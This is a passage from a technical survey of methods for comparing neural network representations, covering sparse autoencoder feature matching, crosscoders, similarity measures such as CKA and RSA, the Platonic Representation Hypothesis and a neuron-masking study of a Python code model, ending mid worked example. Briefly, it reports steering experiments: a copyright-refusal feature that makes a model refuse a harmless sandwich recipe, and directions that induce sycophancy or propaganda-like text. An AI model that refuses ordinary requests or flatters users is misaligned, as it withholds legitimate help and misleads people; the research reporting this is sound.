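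A dictionary compared with itself would score 1. Changing only the SAE seed lowers the score by 0.194, changing the model's seed lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. By this rough estimate, about 60 per cent of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba comes from retraining the SAE. The estimate may somewhat understate the share due to architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates for the best match. The older type of SAE that Wang and colleagues used in their main experiment also tends to be more consistent across seeds.

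A feature in Pythia's layer $l$ was most likely to have its counterpart around Mamba's layer $2l$, which agrees with Wolfram and Schein's finding that similar layers tend to lie at similar fractions of depth.

#### From matched features to matched dictionaries

Pairing features one by one does not show whether two dictionaries arrange their concepts alike, for instance whether "joy" is closer to "love" than to "Tuesday" in both. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. After pairing the features, they put the decoder vectors in matching order and compared the two sets with SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation, and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between features.

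SVCCA gave 0.70 for the matched features between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, and 0.009 for random pairs. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) examined the same two models and found a peak of 0.73, with random scores of at most 0.034. The middle layers were the most alike in both studies. RSA scores were much lower, at about 0.2 in both, so the dictionaries were more similar in the directions they span than in the distances between individual features.

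These scores describe only the pairs left after filtering. Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which a feature responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose two features shared no word among the tokens that activated them most, and pairs in which several features of one model had the same partner in the other. This left 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs, and only 7 per cent in a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1.

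The choice of filters can determine how similar two models appear. Between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, removing features that shared a partner cut the number of pairs from 7,788 to 3,152 and raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. Son and colleagues found a smaller effect between the two Gemma models, where the peak score rose from 0.69 to 0.73 when each feature could have only one partner.

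The punctuation filter is defensible because a model's activations at an exclamation mark also contain information about the words before it, so two features that are both active there may represent different things. When Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same one-layer model, dropping features that responded to full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while dropping features for randomly chosen tokens had no effect. Requiring a shared word is harder to defend as neutral because it selects pairs for agreement. Comparing the surviving pairs with random pairings shows that the pairing matters, but it excludes the 70 to 90 per cent of pairs that the filters removed. Lan and colleagues accordingly claim similarity only for parts of the feature spaces.

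SAE quality can matter more than the difference between models. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs for each layer of Pythia-70m, using different seeds and only 100 million tokens. The average SVCCA between SAEs for the same layer was 0.376, well below the 0.70 they found between two different Gemma models with better-trained SAEs. They also compared the Pythia SAEs with SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights. Only about 1 per cent of pairs remained after filtering, and their scores were very low, so the similarity between trained models does not come only from the text that both process.

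#### How pairing can mislead

Searching for the best partner always inflates the score. Wang and colleagues searched 589,824 Mamba features for the best match to each Pythia feature. Rare features are especially likely to produce misleading scores when the sample has few tokens. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, so a feature that is active on 0.18 per cent of tokens would be active on only about 40 of them. If two much rarer features were each active once, by chance on the same token, their correlation would be 1.

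Pairing features can also hide agreement between models. Suppose model A's SAE has one feature for all month names and model B's has twelve, one for each month. If the months appear equally often and are rare in the text, each of the twelve features has a correlation of only about 0.29 with the general feature. A threshold of 0.7 would then leave model A's feature unmatched, although both dictionaries represent months well. This can happen between dictionaries of different sizes, since a larger SAE often splits a general feature of a smaller one into several specific features.

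A shared random seed is a less obvious reason for SAEs to agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match features between adjacent layers. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope SAEs in their Gemma 2 comparisons. The shared seed probably had less effect there, because SAEs for models of different widths have initial weight matrices of different shapes, but ruling out an effect would require SAEs with different seeds.

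### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder avoids matching by giving both models the same list of features from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for comparing layers and models. For one input, let $\mathbf{a}^A$ and $\mathbf{a}^B$ be the activation vectors of the two models, which may have different lengths. Each model has its own encoder matrix, and the crosscoder adds up their contributions to get a single list of feature activations:

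$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^A_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{a}^A+W^B_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{a}^B+\mathbf{b}\right).$$

Each model also has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activations from the shared list. If $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ are the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^A$ and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^B$ the two reconstructions, training minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{a}^A-\hat{\mathbf{a}}^A\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{a}^B-\hat{\mathbf{a}}^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert\right).$$

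The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, and it makes a feature cost more when it is more active or has longer decoder vectors. After training, the lengths of the decoder vectors indicate which model uses the feature:

$$R_i^A=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, a value near 1 means it belongs to model A, and a value near 0 means it belongs to model B.

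Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all shared features had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features, and present the work as a preliminary note.

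#### False model-specific features

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to one model. Take a feature with activation 1 that contributes a vector of length $c$ to a model's activations. If its decoder vector has length $r$ and the right direction, its part of the loss is

$$(c-r)^2+\lambda r,$$

which is smallest at $r=c-\lambda/2$, or at $r=0$ if $c$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of 1 in model A gives a decoder length of 0.8, while a contribution of 0.15 in model B gives a length of zero. $R^A$ is then exactly 1, and the feature appears to be absent from model B, where it is only weak.

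A crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose both decoder vectors have length 1. One shared feature with activation 1 then has a sparsity penalty of $\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda$. Two separate features, each with activation 1, have the same total penalty, $\lambda+\lambda$, and reconstruct the activations equally well. Apart from the limited size of the dictionary, the loss therefore does not favor one shared feature over two that look model-specific.

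Minder and colleagues identified both effects in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They reduced the effects by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature activations across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK does not penalise long decoder vectors, so the shrinkage disappears. A shared feature also takes up one of the limited active places instead of the two that separate features would need. This creates the opposite bias, because the crosscoder can save a place by merging concepts that differ between the models.

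#### Crosscoders for different architectures

Early uses of crosscoders mostly compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied them to models with different architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to align the tokens before training the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activation vectors from the middle layers.

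Their version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the features into three groups in advance: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. Apart from an auxiliary term, its loss is

$$\Big\lVert\mathbf{a}^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_i\mathbf{d}_i^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\mathbf{a}^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_i\mathbf{d}_i^B\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Features in $I_A$ cannot help reconstruct model B, so nothing in training pushes them to become shared. In an artificial test where the true concepts were known, this version found more of the model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder did. However, it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to a single model.

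Dividing the features into groups assumes in advance that some belong to only one model. If 5 per cent of the features are reserved for single models, that share does not measure how different the models are, because a comparison of two identical models would reserve just as many. The method therefore needs an outside check, and Jiralerspong and Bricken built one by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They translated a feature's direction with this map, added the original and translated directions to the activations of their respective models, and had another language model rate how similar the resulting answers were. A feature counted as highly exclusive if its effect did not carry over to the other model. Features from the dedicated groups scored as more exclusive than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder.

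The Qwen-specific features included one for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda-like text about the Tiananmen Square protests, which it normally refuses to discuss, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Both features had strong effects in their own models but almost none in the other model.

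The shared features also seem to correspond between the two models, at least for some concepts. Without using the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction that makes Llama sycophantic. They then used the most similar shared features to translate it into Qwen's activation space, and the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

The features still depend on the random seed. In three runs with different seeds, the feature for Communist Party alignment appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. Several narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, were also inconsistent. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that most features in the exclusive groups do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and that an exclusive feature does not show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may well represent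 Communist Party alignment another way, for instance through a combination of features.

Universal SAEs use a related design. Thasarathan and colleagues proposed them in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and tested them on vision models. A crosscoder combines the activations of all models to compute its features, whereas a universal SAE encodes one model $m$ at a time and uses the result to reconstruct every model $n$:

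$$\mathcal{L}_m=\sum_{n}\left\lVert\mathbf{a}^{n}-W^{n}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}^{m}(\mathbf{a}^{m})\right\rVert .$$

This loss is low only if the features computed from one model predict the activations of the others. It therefore favours concepts that all the models represent, so a universal SAE is better suited to finding what models have in common than how they differ.

Both designs need matched inputs and a new training run for each set of models. Adding an eleventh model to a study of ten means training a new dictionary or extending the old one, which may change the features. With separate SAEs, the existing dictionaries stay the same, but each pair of models needs its own feature matching.

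### Concepts nobody listed in advance

SAEs and crosscoders can find features that a fixed list of concepts would miss. In their second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. They had suspected political differences between Llama and Qwen from earlier research, but they had not known about this feature, and a researcher listing concepts beforehand would probably not have included it. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. Weakening it removed the refusals, although the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work.

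Wilam's concept inventories avoid having to match features between models. He lists the constructs of a programming language before examining any model, then scores every model on the same list. However, the sets of active neurons he uses for this are a much coarser description than SAE features, and they cannot reveal a concept missing from the list, such as the difference between safe and unsafe code.

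An SAE feature with a convincing description still needs testing before anyone adds it to such a list. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that many features had explanations that scored well, even though hardly any of the features were stable across seeds. It is therefore sensible to retrain the dictionary several times and keep only the features that reappear. Researchers can then write prompts with and without a feature's concept and compare the models on those prompts, which doesn't require matching features between models.

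## Comparing how networks arrange the same inputs

A neural network maps each prompt to a point in its activation space. Two networks' spaces may have different axes and numbers of dimensions, but we can measure which prompts are close together in each. If `for` loops are near `while` loops and far from import statements in both spaces, the networks arrange these inputs similarly, even if they use different neurons. Measures that compare these arrangements do not require matching neurons or features between the networks.

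### Five measures on one small example

Suppose network A has two neurons, network B has three, and both receive the same three prompts:

| Prompt | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|
| `for` loop | (4, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |
| `while` loop | (2, 3) | (1, 3, 1) |
| import statement | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

Let $X$ be the matrix of A's activations, with one row per prompt and one column per neuron. Let $Y$ be the corresponding matrix for B, and let $n$ be the number of prompts.

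Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances. Each network gives a list of $n(n-1)/2$ distances, one for every pair of inputs, and the score is the correlation between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\rho\left(\mathbf{d}^A,\mathbf{d}^B\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is often Spearman's rank correlation. In network A, the `for` and `while` loops are 2.24 apart, the `while` loop and the import are 2.83 apart, and the `for` loop and the import are 4.12 apart. In network B, the corresponding distances are 1.73, 2.45 and 3.00. The distances are in the same order in both networks, so RSA with Spearman's correlation is 1.

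Linear CKA compares dot products. One first centres the activations by subtracting each neuron's mean, then computes the dot product between every pair of inputs. This gives an $n\times n$ table for each network, $K$ for A and $L$ for B, whatever the networks' widths. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each read as one long list:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

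For the example, the calculation goes as follows.

1. A's neurons have means 2 and 2, so its centred rows are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). B's neurons have means 1, 2 and 1, so its centred rows are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, −1).
2. The dot products between these rows give

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&-4\\0&1&-1\\-4&-1&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-2\\0&1&-1\\-2&-1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

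3. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 8 + 8 + 1 + 1 + 8 + 1 + 15 = 42, leaving out the zeros.
4. The squared entries add up to 76 for $K$ and 24 for $L$, so CKA is $42/\sqrt{76\times 24}=0.98$.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of pair $i$ and $m$ is the smaller of the two widths, a common summary is

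$$\mathrm{CCA}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2 .$$

The example scores exactly 1 only because it has so few inputs. Three centred inputs can vary in only two dimensions, and both networks use both of them, so some weighted sum of one network's activations can reproduce any pattern in the other. SVCCA and PWCCA are variants meant to make CCA more robust. SVCCA first discards the directions along which the activations vary least, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

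Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how well one arrangement fits on top of the other. After centring, one rescales each matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1, pads the narrower one with columns of zeros, and rotates or reflects it to fit:

$$d^2=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2 = 2-2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* .$$

The first norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The squared distance ranges from 0, for a perfect fit, to 2. In the example it is 0.017.

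Nearest-neighbour overlap, also called mutual k-nearest neighbours, uses only which inputs are closest. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in network A, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

In both networks, the two loops are each other's nearest neighbours, and `while` is the nearest neighbour of `import`. With $k=1$, the score is therefore 1, but random neighbours would score 0.5 on average because there are so few inputs.

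RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap depend only on the order of distances, so both show perfect agreement here even though the proportions differ. In A, the distance from `for` to `import` is 1.84 times the distance between the two loops, and in B it is 1.73 times.

### Large and small directions

CKA and CCA are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write both in terms of the main directions along which each network's activations vary:

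$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{a}\lambda_i\,\mu_a\,M_{ia}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_a\mu_a^2}} .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_a$ are proportional to the variance along direction $i$ in network A and direction $a$ in network B, respectively. $M_{ia}$ is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along the two directions. CCA adds up the same $M_{ia}$ with equal weights. A direction with ten times the variance of another in both networks therefore counts a hundred times as much in CKA, but equally in CCA.

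This explains the opposite failures that Ding and colleagues found in BERT. CCA gives small directions as much weight as large ones, although they differ between training runs partly by chance, while CKA hardly changes when they are deleted. Suppose a network's activations have sizes 10, 3, 3 and 3 along four directions. Deleting the three smaller ones removes 21 per cent of the variance, but the CKA between the old and new versions is still 0.99. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.23, a more noticeable change. In Ding and colleagues' deletion test on BERT, PWCCA detected the loss once the sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen to 75 per cent, Procrustes at 70 per cent, and CKA only at 63 per cent.

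### Testing the measures against known differences

To go beyond single examples, Ding and colleagues collected representations from many models and took the one with the most accurate behaviour as a reference. They computed each representation's distance from the reference and its difference from the reference in accuracy, then correlated the two rankings. A useful measure should give larger distances where behaviour differs more. Their results for BERT models were:

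| What varied between representations | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer | Accuracy of a sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training seed and deleted directions | Accuracy of a sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences where shared words mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
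| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes ranks first or second in every row. The third row is encouraging because the activations came from ordinary sentences, yet the measures detected differences that affected behaviour on other, harder sentences. However, all three measures nearly failed in the last two rows, so small distances between representations are poor evidence that two models will behave alike on unusual inputs.

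*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. The first of its two kinds of ground truth is the models' predictions. Among ten models that differ only in their training seed, pairs with a greater distance between their representations should also differ more in accuracy or disagree more on individual inputs.

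The other ground truth comes from differences that the researchers created on purpose by training groups of models on correct or randomised labels, on data with or without a shortcut that reveals the label, or with different amounts of data augmentation. A good measure should score models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. In a further test, it should score nearby layers of one model as more similar than distant ones.

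No measure was best on every test. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. The best measure for vision was a Jaccard score on sets of nearest neighbours, which is closely related to nearest-neighbour overlap. The ranking also changed from test to test within a domain. For BERT models that classify film reviews, the neighbour score was better than CKA at distinguishing models that had learned the shortcut (0.64 against 0.38, where 1 is perfect), but worse at distinguishing models that had trained on random labels (0.35 against 0.59).

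Preprocessing also mattered. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they rescale the activations scored 0.49 and 0.86 on the random-label test for the same BERT models. So a claim that two networks are "similar according to Procrustes" is incomplete without a description of the preprocessing.

CKA ranked first for language models in the ReSi benchmark, which is a reasonable but limited argument for using it on them. ReSi tested classifiers, mostly at their last hidden layer, and ranked the measures separately for each architecture. It does not show which measure best compares the middle layers of two code models with different widths.

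### When the score changes and the function does not

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues points out that if two models behave differently, their representations must normally differ at some layer, but models that behave alike may also have quite different representations.

CKA can even give a low score to two networks that compute exactly the same function. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated SwiGLU neurons with equal variance, multiplying one neuron's activations by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 to compensate, lowers the CKA between the original layer and the rescaled one to 0.20. A factor of 100 lowers it to 0.10. The score falls because the rescaled neuron's variance dominates one of the two tables of dot products. Standardising each neuron first restores a score of 1.

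A single unusual input can push the score the other way. Suppose two networks have 100 neurons each and represent 1,000 inputs as independent noise, except that the same input has activations about 30 times the usual size in both. Linear CKA is then about 0.97, although the representations have nothing in common except that unusual input. Nearest-neighbour overlap would stay close to chance, because each input contributes only a thousandth of the score.

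### Too few inputs and too few neurons

Similarity scores tend to be too high when there are few inputs. In the example with three prompts, the five incorrect ways to match A's prompts with B's have CKA scores from 0.42 to 0.91. A score of 0.98 on three inputs is therefore much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

The dependence of CKA's chance level on width comes from the same kind of accidental agreement. Gröger and colleagues show that for two independent networks with standardised, uncorrelated neurons, the squared covariances between A's neurons and B's neurons add up on average to

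$$\frac{d_A d_B}{n-1},$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the widths. Each pair of neurons has a small covariance by chance. The squares cannot cancel out, and wide networks have millions of pairs. RSA and Procrustes also use all pairwise distances or dot products, so their chance scores depend on width as well.

Recording too few neurons usually lowers the measured similarity. Kang and colleagues found that CKA and CCA underestimate similarity when researchers record only part of a network, as they must with brains. The directions of variation in the sample no longer line up with those of the full network, and the directions with less variation are the first to be lost in noise.

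The size of the effect depends on how many directions the activations really use. If the full network has an effective dimensionality $D=(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$ and one records $N$ random mixtures of its neurons, a short calculation puts the CKA between the sample and the full network at about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(D+1)/N}} .$$

With $D=50$, the measured similarity is 0.70 for a sample of 50 neurons and 0.95 for a sample of 500, although a perfect measure would give 1 in both cases. Kang and colleagues propose a correction that assumes the variances $\lambda_i$ fall off as a power law. It can recover only the leading directions, because the sample contains too little information about the rest. Comparing complete layers of artificial networks avoids this bias, but it returns when a study keeps only a small selection of neurons.

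### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim based on such measures, proposing that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption both record the same event, so a network that models either one well should end up representing that event. They suggest three reasons why scale would help convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few. The functions a larger network can learn are more likely to include the best representation. Larger networks also have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

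Their main evidence uses nearest-neighbour overlap. Across 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike in which photographs they represented as similar. The researchers then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching images to vision models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched the vision models' among the images. Language models with more overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

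The overlap was small. A later replication tested one of these pairs, the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and the vision model DINOv2, on 1,024 caption–image pairs with $k=10$ and found a score of 0.135. This means the two models shared an average of 1.35 of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. The choice of measure also mattered. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues saw only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

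#### Neighbours, distances and the larger layout

When Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores of 204 language–vision pairs, the link between score and capability weakened for Procrustes, as it did for CKA, but not for nearest-neighbour overlap. The correlation between the Procrustes score and language ability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because two networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but two networks can have the same neighbours without the same overall geometry.

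*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores the size of distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the least total length, and counts the links shared by the trees of each pair of networks. After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance, and the trend with capability remained. The new scores ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as nearest-neighbour overlap ($\rho=0.97$).

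This close match arises largely from how minimum spanning trees are built. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that such a tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up about 88 per cent of the shared links in language–vision pairs. Most of the "global" agreement therefore repeats the agreement already found about nearest neighbours.

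The findings about distances are more informative. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{D}_A-\log \tilde{D}_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde{D}_A$ and $\tilde{D}_B$ are the link's lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. For shared neighbours, 86 per cent of the original score remained at $\tau=1$, 39 per cent at 0.1 and 6 per cent at 0.01. If the mismatches follow an exponential distribution, all three figures fit an average difference of about 17 per cent in length. So the models do agree roughly on these distances. What weakens the hypothesis is that the trend with capability flattens as $\tau$ gets smaller, which means that more capable models do not come much closer to agreeing on exact distances.

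#### Finer distinctions

The most serious objection concerns the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more candidate neighbours. With 1,024 candidates, the ten nearest are the closest 1 per cent, and two models can agree just by placing cars near other cars. With millions, the vision model's nearest neighbours may be photographs of cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. The overlap between OpenLLaMA-3B and DINOv2 fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the candidates increased to 15 million. On a set of one million, the trend with language ability also disappeared.

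A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, and it is much harder for two networks to share the same ten nearest neighbours when there are 15 million candidates. When Koepke and colleagues instead set $k$ to 1 per cent of the candidates, the score stayed stable as the number of candidates grew, and the trend came back. The results therefore suggest that the networks' representations match on broad categories but not on details.

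On photographs from the ImageNet dataset, agreement between language and vision models stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and it stayed well below the agreement between two vision models. Measured with RSA, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level found between vision models, compared with 83 to 92 per cent when measured with CKA. CKA gives the higher figure because it mostly reflects a few large directions, and these are what the two kinds of model share.

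Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off instead of following the original trend. The trend partly continued on two older tests of language ability.

Agreement between models that receive the same kind of data held up much better. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 among millions of candidates. Six language models from different families also ordered the captions within each ImageNet category in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Two models that both receive code are much more like these pairs than like a language model paired with a vision model, so the doubts about the Platonic hypothesis give little reason to expect code models to disagree. However, none of these studies tested code.

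Finding that two networks give the same inputs the same neighbours would not prove that the networks share a model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not establish what the structure represents, and that two networks could have similar structure because both learned the same spurious correlation.

### Which concept, and at which layer

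A high similarity score can give little indication of why two networks match. Wolfram and Schein looked up the ten nearest neighbours of a web article about ice climbing among about 2,000 other texts. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of these neighbours in common. The shared texts included a binge-drinking story, a baking quiz and a criminal case in Sweden, and seemed unrelated to ice climbing, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The overlap may reflect the texts' last lines rather than their subjects, particularly since Wolfram and Schein recorded activations at the final token.

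Layer 30 of the same Llama model gave ten completely different neighbours, six of which it shared with layer 40 of Gemma. Wolfram and Schein found no obvious feature that connected these neighbours. Reporting only the best score over all pairs of layers would hide this change in the kind of agreement. Wolfram and Schein published the whole table of layer-by-layer scores, which shows which layers of the two networks agree but doesn't identify what they agree about.

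A single average can also hide complete disagreement about one concept. Suppose researchers compare two code models on 1,000 prompts, 20 of them about exception handling. If the models' nearest-neighbour overlap is 0 on those 20 prompts and 0.50 on the rest, the average is 0.49, only 0.01 lower than if the overlap were 0.50 on every prompt. Researchers can expose this disagreement by reporting the overlap separately for each group of prompts, but they could not determine from a group's score which property of the prompts caused it.

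Computing a separate CKA score for each concept is riskier because each score then rests on few inputs. With 50 prompts and a width of 3,584, independent noise would score about 0.99. Even after calibration, a score for 50 `for` loops would measure how similarly two models arrange those loops relative to one another. It would not show whether either model distinguishes a `for` loop from the word "for" in a comment, or which neurons to switch off to test this.

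## Thresholded neuron activity: from activations to sets

Unlike a geometric score, thresholding can identify which units respond to a `for` loop. It turns a layer's response to each prompt into a binary mask, and researchers can intersect these masks or subtract one from another. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam used these masks to separate a model's response to a Python construct from its response to the construct's keyword.

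He studied a small eight-layer transformer that OpenAI trained on Python code. The model comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to zero during training so that each neuron has only a few connections. OpenAI's model card, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists its size as 0.4 billion parameters.

### The procedure in CSP-Atlas

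The inventory has 106 concepts. Of these, 43 are grammatical constructs, such as `for` loops, imports and list comprehensions, which correspond to node types in Python's abstract syntax tree (the tree that a parser builds from a program). The other 63 are builtins, which are the functions, types and exceptions that Python provides without an import, such as `print`, `int` and `ValueError`.

1. Concept prompts: for a pair such as `for` and `print`, a script writes valid Python snippets that apply the construct to the builtin. It varies the variable names, the location of the code (top level, function or class method) and the unrelated code around it. Wilam keeps 50 snippets per pair and discards those that the model predicts especially badly.
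2. Checker prompts: 58 concepts have a keyword that can also appear outside its usual role. Each of them gets 50 prompts with the keyword in a string, a comment, a variable name, a dictionary key or a printed message. One example for `break` is `x = 42 # break`. A script confirms that the construct itself is absent.
3. Recording: each prompt passes through the model once, and Wilam records the output of every MLP block at the last token.
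4. Thresholding: a unit counts as active if its absolute activation exceeds $\varepsilon$.
5. Consistency filter: within each group of 50 prompts, only units that are active in at least $C$ per cent of them stay in the mask.
6. Intersection: for a construct, Wilam intersects the masks from its pairings with different builtins. A unit that responds to `print` drops out because it is inactive when the loop contains something else. For a builtin, he intersects across constructs. The result is the concept's mask, $A$.
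7. Split: the checker prompts give a second mask, $B$. The units fall into a concept-only set $A\setminus B$, a shared set $A\cap B$ and a token-only set $B\setminus A$.

The concept fraction is then

$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}.$$

The units in these masks are output coordinates, not hidden neurons.

The number of pairs is unclear. Wilam describes the 1,276 pairs as every combination of construct and builtin, but 43 constructs and 63 builtins make 2,709 combinations. The figure of 1,276 does match the study's total of 63,800 prompts, at 50 per pair. With 1,276 pairs, a construct appears with about 30 builtins on average, so most constructs' masks cannot use all 63 builtins, although the description of the method implies that they do.

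Recording at the last token makes sense because that token can attend to everything before it. However, the keyword's distance from the end of the prompt can vary. The example `x = 42 # break` ends on the keyword, while a concept prompt may continue with unrelated code. Some of the difference between $A$ and $B$ could therefore come from the keyword's position rather than its grammatical role.

### A worked example

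Suppose a layer has eight units, and three concept prompts and two checker prompts for `for` activate the following ones:

| Prompt | Active units |
|---|---|
| Loop over a list | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| Loop over a dictionary | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| Loop over a range | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| "for" in a comment | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| "for" in a string | 1, 2, 4, 7 |

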